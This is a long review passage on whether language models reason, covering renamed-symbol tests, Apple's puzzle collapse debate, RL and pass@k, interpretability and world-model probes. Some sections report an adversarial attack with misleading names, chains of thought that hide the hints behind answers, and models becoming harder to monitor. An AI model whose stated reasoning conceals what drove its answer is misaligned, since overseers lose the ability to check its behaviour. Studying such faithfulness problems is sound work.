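Random strings are also a fairly gentle test, because nobody chose them to mislead a model. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to find the most misleading names. It proposed new names for a planning task and received a reward whenever a target model failed the task. The resulting names cut success by over 70%, even on fairly easy tasks, and names optimised against one model also worked on others. The targets included o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are old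 by now, so it is unclear how badly such names would affect the strongest current models. A high score with random names does not rule out this weakness, which matters most when someone has a reason to exploit it.

### Do people slip on such changes too?

Psychologists have known for decades that people's performance often varies in ways similar to the models'. Critics nonetheless often assume that people would pass these tests easily. Mirzadeh and colleagues, for example, wrote that a grade-school student who really understood mathematics would not be expected to vary as the models did when only the names changed.

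The best-known example is Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose A and 4, or A alone. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox changed the rule to "if a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19". Nearly three quarters of their participants chose correctly, checking the beer drinker and the underage customer, while almost nobody solved the abstract version. The two versions have the same logic, as do Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld.

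Irrelevant numbers mislead people as well. Around 1980, French researchers told primary-school children that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children calculated an age.

Failing a renamed problem doesn't prove that LLMs do not reason, because by that standard the selection task would show that most adults don't either. A better conclusion is that both people and LLMs reason more dependably about familiar things. LLMs' failures can still do harm, and they are usually harder to anticipate than people's. For example, it is hard to imagine an adult who always solves Alice's riddle with one sister but never with four.

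Results also depend on whether a model is allowed to reason before it answers. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and concluded that they respond to how a problem looks instead of what it requires. All nine answered without extended reasoning, as people tend to do when they get riddles wrong.

### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, another group at Apple, including several of the GSM-Symbolic researchers, made problems longer instead of rewording them. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) argued that ordinary mathematics tests were too open to contamination. They noted that people had done better on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics exam, than on the 2024 one, while models had done worse, as one would expect if the models had trained on the 2024 questions.

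They used four puzzles that can grow to any size:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** the disk puzzle described earlier, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks.
- **Checker Jumping:** n red and n blue checkers in a row swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the one empty space or jump over a single checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
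- **Blocks World:** the same kind of task as Blocksworld above.

The main comparison was between models with and without long chains of thought: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" turned on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 against the ordinary LLM DeepSeek-V3. Each of the four attempted every puzzle 25 times at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning versions, or better, and wrote much less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning versions did better. On large ones, both kinds of model solved almost none. In Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

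The chains of thought changed in a similar way. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones. On harder puzzles it found the solution late, and past the collapse it found none. The models wrote longer chains as the puzzles grew, but near the collapse the chains became shorter, although the models were well below their length limits. This shortening was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues took it as evidence of a basic limit on what extra computation can do for such models.

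In one Tower of Hanoi test, the prompt included a short recursive procedure that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. The models only had to follow it, but surprisingly, their accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks as without it.

### Did the test measure reasoning or typing?

The most widely shared reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days and blamed the design of the original experiments. According to a footnote, Lawsen had the idea for the comment and ran its experiments, and the AI model Claude Opus would have been listed as first author if the preprint site's rules had allowed it. The acknowledgements credit Claude with most of the writing. Lawsen later said the comment was intended as satire but readers had taken it for serious research, according to a passage quoted in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). These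 origins don't settle whether the comment's arguments are right, and the arguments vary a lot in quality.

The weakest argument is that the models ran out of room to write their answers. A Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so the solution for eight disks takes about 2,550, and the models could write 64,000. Lawsen estimates that the limit would only matter at about 12 or 13 disks. The revised comment concedes this and suggests instead that models choose to stop early. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

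Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that the first wrong move came long before the end. With eight disks and 255 moves, it typically came around move 40 or 50 (the paper gives both figures). With ten disks and 1,023 moves, it came around move 100. Stopping early to save space would explain an unfinished list, but not a wrong move after some 400 tokens. To test whether random sampling was to blame, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token. It then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine.

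One correct objection is that some of the puzzles had no solution. River Crossing is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the original paper counted every failure on those cases against the models. Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases and answered that the models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, July 2025) reran River Crossing using only solvable cases and a model Apple had not tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini had little trouble with the smallest puzzles, and it reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That solution takes 197 crossings, but they follow a simple pattern in which one pair ferries the others across, a pair at a time, and nobody is ever separated from their agent. Gemini struggled most with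 four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work. So the size of a puzzle is a poor measure of its difficulty, and River Crossing did not show the general collapse that Apple had reported.

**The models could write a program instead.** Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Their accuracy was "very high", although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues objected that such programs are almost certainly in the training data. They compared the request to a student asking to use software in an exam on integration by hand. Both sides have a point, because they were testing different abilities.

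Lawsen also made the smaller point that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, even though the simulator accepted any that worked. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding one that merely works. The prompt in the revised paper no longer asks for the shortest.

### Taking the puzzle one step at a time

To test whether long answers were the problem, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, each time starting from where the last answer had left the disks. It still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, beginning to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but got stuck in loops.

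*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, October 2025) went further by having models make one move at a time through a program that blocked illegal moves and reported where every disk was. The models no longer had to keep track of the disks, yet they did worse than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They often returned to an earlier position and repeated the same moves. The researchers suggest that a model can recite a memorised sequence when it writes the whole solution, but not when it works step by step.

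That may be right, but the evidence is limited. The step-by-step test covered only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, with one run each and without their reasoning modes. Each prompt also included every earlier move, and Sinha and colleagues had found in a different task that models tend to do worse when the prompt contains their own earlier mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues' million-step system avoided this problem by keeping only the latest move from the history in each prompt.

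Comparing these tests helps to separate devising a procedure from carrying it out:

| Tower of Hanoi test | Did the model have to find the method? | Did it have to keep track of the disks? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues, standard version | Yes | Yes, throughout | Collapse from 7 to 8 disks |
| Shojaee and colleagues, algorithm supplied | No | Yes, throughout | Much the same |
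| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, a few moves at a time | Yes | Within each answer | Failure at about 8 disks |
| Su and colleagues, one move at a time | Yes | No | Worse than answering in one go |
| Lawsen, write a program | Yes | No | Success with 15 disks |
| Meyerson and colleagues, one move per call, with voting | No | For one move | Success with 20 disks |

The models of early 2025 could write a program that solves Tower of Hanoi. This shows recall more than invention, because the program appears in many textbooks. But the models could not reliably carry out the steps in text. Supplying the algorithm made little difference because they probably knew it already, and their difficulty was in following it.

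Shojaee and colleagues reply that supplying an algorithm also did not help with Checker Jumping, a puzzle that models are less likely to have memorised. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle amounts to trying every legal move and backing up when stuck. It doesn't specify which move to make, so following it is nearly as much work as solving the puzzle unaided.

The strongest evidence for Apple's view may be that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. In the shortest solutions, the first 1,023 moves for twelve disks are identical to the complete solution for ten, so a program following the algorithm would do equally well on both up to that point. Claude was evidently not following it consistently, and the number of disks was affecting moves that it should not have affected.

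Choosing to write code is a separate ability, and often the sensible one to use, since a person with a computer wouldn't write out 32,767 moves by hand. Apple could reasonably forbid tools in order to study unaided reasoning, but its results are then little guide to how a system with tools would perform. Shojaee and colleagues also asked how a model that cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. But it is possible to have one ability without the other. Many programmers would lose their place in a 255-move puzzle and still write a correct program to solve it.

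The shrinking chains of thought are harder to interpret. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw a similar drop in length and think the model gives up when a puzzle looks too hard. Lawsen thinks models misjudge how much they can write. If either explanation is right, the drop is a behavior that training might change rather than the basic limit Apple suspected. None of these experiments tests which explanation is correct.

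### Has the collapse gone away?

Newer models have solved some longer problems. GPT-5, released two months after Apple's paper, wrote a valid 1,729-step plan without tools for one of the elevator tasks set by Corrêa and colleagues. The plan is nearly seven times as long as the solution to the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the group's 45 Blocksworld tasks, five more than the planning program Scorpion Maidu. The tasks were new, so the models had to devise each plan as well as write it out.

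But newer models still have a limit. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended Apple's approach to nine puzzles and models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. It reports that performance on Tower of Hanoi still collapses sharply once the solution is longer than a model can keep track of. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model that can manage ten times as many moves can handle only three or four more disks.

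It is also still hard to predict which problems a model will fail on. GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks in one of Corrêa and colleagues' eight fields but only 10 of 45 in another, which involved robots painting floor tiles. When random names replaced the original ones, it solved 38 tasks in the first field and 3 in the second.

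## Is the computation behind an answer made of rules or shortcuts?

GPT-5 solved every task in one field and few in another, and test scores don't show why. Researchers have tried to find out whether a model follows general procedures or relies on many shortcuts, each good only for some cases, by examining the text it writes before answering, the changes that reinforcement learning makes to it, and the activity inside its network.

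### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A chain of thought reads like an explanation of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call it faithful if that explanation is true. An unfaithful chain can still be useful, because writing it may improve the answer for reasons that have little to do with its content.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small models from scratch on letter puzzles, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The puzzles used two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each question required two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate result before the answer.

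The model was always right on combinations it had practised. When trained on three of the four possible combinations and tested on the fourth, it got 0.01% of the questions right. When the missing combination was moving the first letter to the end twice, the model always wrote the correct intermediate result but almost always gave a wrong final answer, apparently because it continued as it would for the most similar combination it had practised.

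In another test, the model was trained to apply the two operations in one order and then had to apply them in the other. This time all its final answers were right, but all its intermediate results were wrong. The order does not affect the final answer, so the model could write the steps in the order it was trained on and still get the answer right.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" beyond the training data. They support this with a theorem:

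loss on new questions ≤ loss on training questions + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training data grows

Here B is the largest possible loss, and Δ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much the distribution of new questions differs from that of the training questions. The theorem guarantees good results when Δ is small, but because it only sets an upper limit, it doesn't rule them out when Δ is large.

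The training was also very narrow, since two operations allow only four combinations. Redhardt and colleagues trained networks on many more combinations, and those networks did handle new ones. Zhao and colleagues found that a further round of training quickly restored accuracy when only about 0.015% of its data were examples of the missing combination, so the model had probably already learned most of what it needed.

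Kambhampati's group asked whether the intermediate text has to be about the problem. In *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), small transformers had to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The researchers used the working of A*, a classic search algorithm, as the intermediate text. At each step, A* explores the square with the lowest value of f = g + h, where g is the distance travelled from the start and h is the estimated distance left. A program can check every line of this working.

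The researchers trained one model on 500,000 mazes with the correct working, another on the same mazes with only the solutions, and a third with working from other mazes. They then tested all three on new mazes of the same kind and on cave-like mazes, which contain loops, unlike the training mazes.

| Intermediate text in training | Solved, same kind of maze | Solved, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
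| None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct working | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Working for a different maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The irrelevant working helped slightly more than the correct working. Reinforcement learning did not reliably make the working more accurate. In a model trained on another type of maze, it raised the share of mazes solved from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct solutions with valid working fell from 81% to 43%. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a similar result in question answering, where models trained on wrong intermediate steps did better than those trained on correct ones.

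Extra tokens may help because each one gives the network another round of computation, whatever the token is. These experiments show that intermediate text can help without meaning what it appears to mean, but they do not show that this is common in large models, which nobody deliberately trains on the wrong intermediate steps. Some tasks also seem to require meaningful text. Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs about chains of thought depend on the text storing intermediate results, such as the current order of the five balls, which irrelevant text would not do.

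In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic tested whether the chains of thought of large reasoning models are faithful. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

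This is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise models by reading their reasoning. It is weaker evidence about how models solve hard problems, because a model can follow a hint without writing any steps but may need them for a long calculation. However, models are becoming less dependent on written steps. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), which reports on tests for the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

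### Can imitating reasoning be reasoning?

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, accept that models imitate people thinking aloud, but argue that this imitation can be a form of reasoning. They understand reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and think this can be purely a matter of behaviour. People also learn many procedures by copying others, and use them successfully without understanding why they work.

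Kempt and Lavie want people to stop calling LLMs "stochastic parrots", a term Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021. Their reason is that a model that writes out steps, tests them and corrects them can learn from its own output, unlike a parrot.

Kempt and Lavie discuss an objection from Felin and Holweg, who distinguish computing an output from reasoning about causes. Someone who reasons about causes has expectations about how the world works, and can therefore reject some conclusions as impossible even if they resemble true ones. Kempt and Lavie agree that models lack this grounding and expect their reasoning to remain brittle because of it, but they don't think this stops it from being reasoning.

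This is a good answer to the claim that imitation can never be reasoning. But Kempt and Lavie's account relies on the model using what it has written, and the maze experiments cast some doubt on that. The model that had learned from mismatched working always wrote invalid working, yet it solved more mazes. Kempt and Lavie also mention a study in which meaningless filler tokens could replace written reasoning, and they see it as a sign that the computation is unlike a person's. Their argument does not make models more dependable, and they do not claim that it does.

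### Does reinforcement learning teach new reasoning?

Researchers can also find out what a model has learned by comparing its abilities before and after reinforcement learning. This training might teach the model new ways to reason, or it might only make the model more likely to produce solutions it could already have found with luck.

Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then

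pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@128 is 99.9%. After reinforcement learning, it is much more dependable on the first problem, solving it 90% of the time, but it never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen to 45%, while its pass@128 has fallen to 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the same models before that training (the base models) in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

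Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the hardest problems in GSM8K, the grade-school problem set described earlier. The base model had solved 25 of these problems and had written at least one correct chain for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised at the time, did not produce fundamentally new reasoning, although distillation from a stronger model did.

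Even if they are right, reinforcement learning may still matter a lot for reliability. A model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts is of little use unless something can pick out the correct attempt. Raising that success rate to 90% is a large practical gain, even if the solution is not new.

### Why failure teaches nothing

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learning may struggle to go further. A widely used method called GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times, and gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then calculates how much better or worse than average each attempt was:

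advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero (in practice a tiny constant prevents division by zero), so the model learns nothing from the problems that are hardest for it.

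In experiments by Cai and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points, much as Yue and colleagues would expect. Cai and colleagues then added three rounds of training. In each round, the model first studied worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, then continued with reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models' average. Since the worked solutions came from a teacher, the gain doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have found them by itself.

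A more controlled experiment suggests that it sometimes can. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer on a puzzle with rules for rewriting strings of letters. For example, "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". The model had to apply such rules repeatedly to reduce a long string to a particular letter. The researchers limited how much the model could write, so on the harder puzzles it didn't have room to apply one rule at a time.

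Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the puzzles at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it solved puzzles at those levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules into valid shortcuts, such as rewriting "bae" directly as "a". Nobody had shown it these shortcuts, and the reward depended only on the final letter and the format.

The researchers also trained the model to imitate its own successful attempts. That worked less well because a successful attempt can include an invalid step, which the model then copies. GRPO also uses failed attempts, so it discourages steps that are more common in failed attempts than in successful ones.

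The model could have memorised these shortcuts, because they were fixed strings. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose LLM, this time on simplifying logical circuits. Two kinds of shortcut that the model had needed in training still worked when the variables had new names, on all 20 test circuits checked for one kind and all 22 for the other. The model also learned to simplify "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" to X, which is valid because the part in brackets can never be true. It applied this rule correctly on 7 of 9 circuits, although its training had neither demonstrated nor required it.

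Applying one rule to new variables is exactly what Marcus said networks would struggle to do. But the gains were limited, since at the hardest level the model solved only 4 of 40 circuits in 16 attempts. In the string puzzle, the shortcuts developed reliably only if the model had already seen several simplifying steps in a row during earlier training.

### Learning to combine skills

The same dependence on earlier training may explain why other studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, one skill at a time. The models often did well on each skill but in almost all cases could not solve problems that required both. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could extend a model's ability to chain problems together, but only if its earlier training had included some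 two-part chains. Without them, the model did not improve, even though it had the separate skills.

Other results are more encouraging. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) studied questions that require a model to combine facts it has memorised with new facts in the prompt. Models that learned the combined task from worked examples scored 90% on familiar facts and reasoning paths but only 18% on new ones. Reinforcement learning closed much of this gap, but only if the model had first mastered each skill separately. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models practised problems made by joining two others. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way scored 69% on problems made by joining three others, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

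Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used reinforcement learning to train models to combine a list of numbers into an expression equal to a target. The models could then build expressions with structures they had not met in training, but they remained weak on one family of structures, even compared with others that took the same number of steps. A model using a general rule for building expressions would not have this weakness.

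In most of these studies, reinforcement learning strengthened or combined abilities that the model already had in part. It is therefore too strong to say either that it only makes existing solutions more likely or that it creates reasoning from nothing. The studies used small open models, and companies now train much larger ones on far more problems, so the limits on what reinforcement learning can add may have changed. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that training in stages took a model to 100% on a family of puzzles that required new strategies.

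### Following a question through the network

Researchers can record the activity of every part of an open model as it works, but a recording shows only which activity accompanies which answer. To find out what causes an answer, they change the activity. For example, they might run the model on two prompts, copy one component's activity from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer changes as they predicted.

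Anthropic used similar methods to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas without writing any steps. Activity representing Dallas led to activity representing Texas, which combined with activity representing capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore identified the state before naming its capital. The researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut at the same time.

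Arithmetic shows a similar mixture. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one path to estimate the total at roughly 92 and another to work out that the last digit must be 5, since 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When asked how it had done the sum, the model gave the school method of carrying the 1, which it had not used.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) had found much the same in several open models. Individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and each neuron made the answers that fitted its pattern more likely. No neuron could do the sum alone, but together they usually produced the right answer. The researchers concluded that the models were using a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

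A collection of partial rules can be very accurate on the kinds of sums it developed to handle, but unlike the school method, it does not automatically extend to numbers of any length. A model can get around this by writing out a long sum in steps short enough for the partial rules to handle.

Anthropic's researchers traced a simplified replacement for the network rather than the network itself, and said the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

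### Variables that nobody programmed

The clearest evidence of rules inside a large model comes from a task that resembles Marcus's experiment with infants. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B two complete examples of a pattern and one unfinished example, such as "cat pen cat, sun box sun, tea hat". The next word should be "tea". The researchers chose the words at random, so the model could not rely on associations between them. It answered correctly 95% of the time.

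They traced this ability to three groups of attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one token to another:

1. In the early layers, some heads compare the words within each example. The third word, "cat", matches the first, so these heads represent it as an instance of A, regardless of what the word is.
2. In the middle layers, other heads use the earlier examples to predict that the next item should also be an A.
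3. In the later layers, a third group finds the word that has the role of A in the unfinished example, "tea", and passes it on as the answer.

To test this account, Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts in which the same word was an A in one and a B in the other. Copying the activity of the first two groups of heads between these prompts pushed the model towards the answer the other rule would give. This would not have happened if the heads had represented only the word itself. For two very simple rules, the model seems to have something close to all five abilities Marcus listed, including extracting the rule from examples.

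In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on similar patterns. They tested for a symbol-like mechanism by changing the activity that marked a word as an A so that it marked the word as a B, then counting how often the network switched to the other rule's answer. Networks trained on 200 examples almost never switched, while those trained on 100,000 always did.

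A larger vocabulary and more rules had similar effects. With 100 words and two rules, networks could answer new questions correctly, but they switched only 5% of the time, so they mostly relied on something else, probably simple statistics about the words. With ten rules and the same 100 words, they switched 95% of the time. Networks with small vocabularies also developed the symbol-like mechanism eventually, if training continued long after they had learned to answer correctly.

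The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed, one at a time, three features that might help the transformer handle symbols, and the mechanism still appeared. It even appeared in plain multilayer networks, the broad family that Marcus had criticised.

However, these networks were all small, and although they represented the roles of words in a similar way to what Yang and colleagues had found in Llama, they used a different method to apply the rule. Llama3-70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku both date from 2024, so the strongest models of late 2026 may use different mechanisms.

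### Which side do these mechanisms support?

Yang and colleagues think their results point towards a resolution of the debate between symbolic and neural approaches. Both sides have some support. Newell and Simon predicted that anything intelligent would turn out to use symbols, and at least one large network does use something like variables when it follows an abstract rule. But these developed through training rather than being built in by engineers, and they developed more readily when the training data were more varied. That counts against the claim that people must build symbolic parts into a network before it can apply abstract rules.

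This does not settle whether such networks are reliable. A very short program would never miss the word patterns that Llama3-70B got wrong 5% of the time. In a trained network, a rule may be only approximate and may operate alongside shortcuts, as in the question about Dallas.

Another of Li and Webb's experiments shows why this is hard to detect from ordinary test scores. They trained networks on data in which each word appeared only as an A or only as a B, so the networks could answer correctly either by following the rule or by remembering each word's role. All of them scored almost perfectly on new questions of the same kind. But when the researchers swapped the words' roles, networks trained with a small vocabulary failed, while those trained with a larger one still answered well.

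## Do language models build models of the world?

To continue a word pattern, Llama3-70B only had to track which word was an A and which was a B. Playing chess or planning a delivery route requires tracking a whole situation, which is what a world model is for. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs have one. Sutskever says that a network learns a world model by learning to predict text. LeCun and Marcus deny this, but all three use the term differently.

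### Three meanings of one term

In the weakest sense, a world model is a record of the world's present state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum whose network turns camera images into a position on a floor plan and uses that position to steer. By the paper's definition, the network has a world model even if it cannot predict what would happen if the robot turned left.

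In a second sense, the one LeCun uses, a world model is a simulator that predicts what an action would cause. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) divided an agent into a large network that learned how its environment develops and a small controller that used this network to choose actions. A survey also titled *World Models* (2026) adds that such a model can leave out any detail that doesn't help with prediction and control.

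Marcus wants a world model to be an explicit structure that people can inspect. His 2025 essay *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* compares a world model to a database, or to the part of a video game that stores each character's location. A programmer can find everything such a system stores about a particular person and correct it.

| Meaning | What it would be in chess | How to test for it |
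|---|---|---|
| Record of the present state | Internal activity that encodes which piece is on each square | Read the activity, alter it, and see whether the moves change to match |
| Simulator | A way to work out the position after a move nobody has made yet | Ask about hypothetical moves |
| Explicit structure | A list of squares and pieces that a person can open and edit | Look for it in the program |

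Li, Viégas and Wattenberg report heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. The table suggests that they were arguing about different claims. Finding a record of the board inside a network refutes the claim that the network knows only which moves tend to follow which. It doesn't show whether the network can predict the effects of actions, which is what LeCun wants to know. It also doesn't answer Marcus's complaint that nobody can point to a database inside an LLM, which would be just as true of a network that never lost track of the board.

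Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) describes a scale, proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, that ranks models by the questions they can answer. For the solar system, a map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where Mercury will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. Mitchell knew of little evidence that LLMs contain detailed simulators of this kind.

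### A board inside the network

The best-known evidence for an internal record comes from Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, and those colours may have changed many times.

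Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as "E6", and the researchers didn't give the network the rules, the layout of the board or the colours of the discs. The move it ranked highest was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They then trained another network without any of the games that start with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That network still made errors only 0.02% of the time, so it could not have been reciting memorised games.

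They looked for the board with a probe, a small separate network trained to predict what is on each square from the larger network's internal activity. At the best layer, the probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong. Similar probes got at least 25% wrong on a network with random weights, so the information must have come from training.

A probe can also find information that a network never uses, so the researchers tested whether this network used its record of the board. They adjusted its activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, while leaving the list of moves the same. The network then averaged 0.12 errors per position in predicting which moves were legal on the altered board, compared with the 2.68 expected if the change had no effect. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce.

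These probes had to be fairly complex, which left some doubt about how much they were working out the board themselves instead of reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. A much simpler probe can read the board in those terms. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later studies agree that the network first updates its record of the board and then uses that record to predict legal moves.

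Marcus describes this as the only solid result of its kind he has seen. The result also depended on the training data. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 110,000 championship games, and its top move was illegal 5% of the time. Another group later found that this network usually failed to treat two openings as equivalent when they led to the same board, while the network trained on random games did well.

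### The taxi that lost its place

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. They give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, makes legal moves in over 99% of positions.

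Their main experiment used the street map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They trained three transformers on taxi routes, written as a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "N, NE, E". One learned from the shortest routes between places, another from slightly varied shortest routes, and the third from random walks. All three gave valid directions for 96% to 99% of new journeys, and the one trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

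The researchers then took pairs of partial routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. Any legal continuation of one route is also legal for the other, so a network with a consistent map should accept the same continuations for both. On this test, where 1 is perfect, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the third network's directions, and the result had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. When they added the same number of random errors to correct directions, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

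Finally, they introduced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones. When each turn had a 1% chance of a random detour, the network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 69% of the time, down from 99%.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the inside of the network trained on random walks, the one with the impossible streets, and found an accurate map. From the network's internal activity, they could reliably read the taxi's current position for 99.6% of intersections, and usually which intersection each turn would lead to. When they edited that activity to move the taxi to a different intersection, the network usually gave the correct turn for the new location. They also found a signal that tracked the direction of the destination. When they switched it off, the turns remained legal, but the taxi could rarely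 reach distant destinations.

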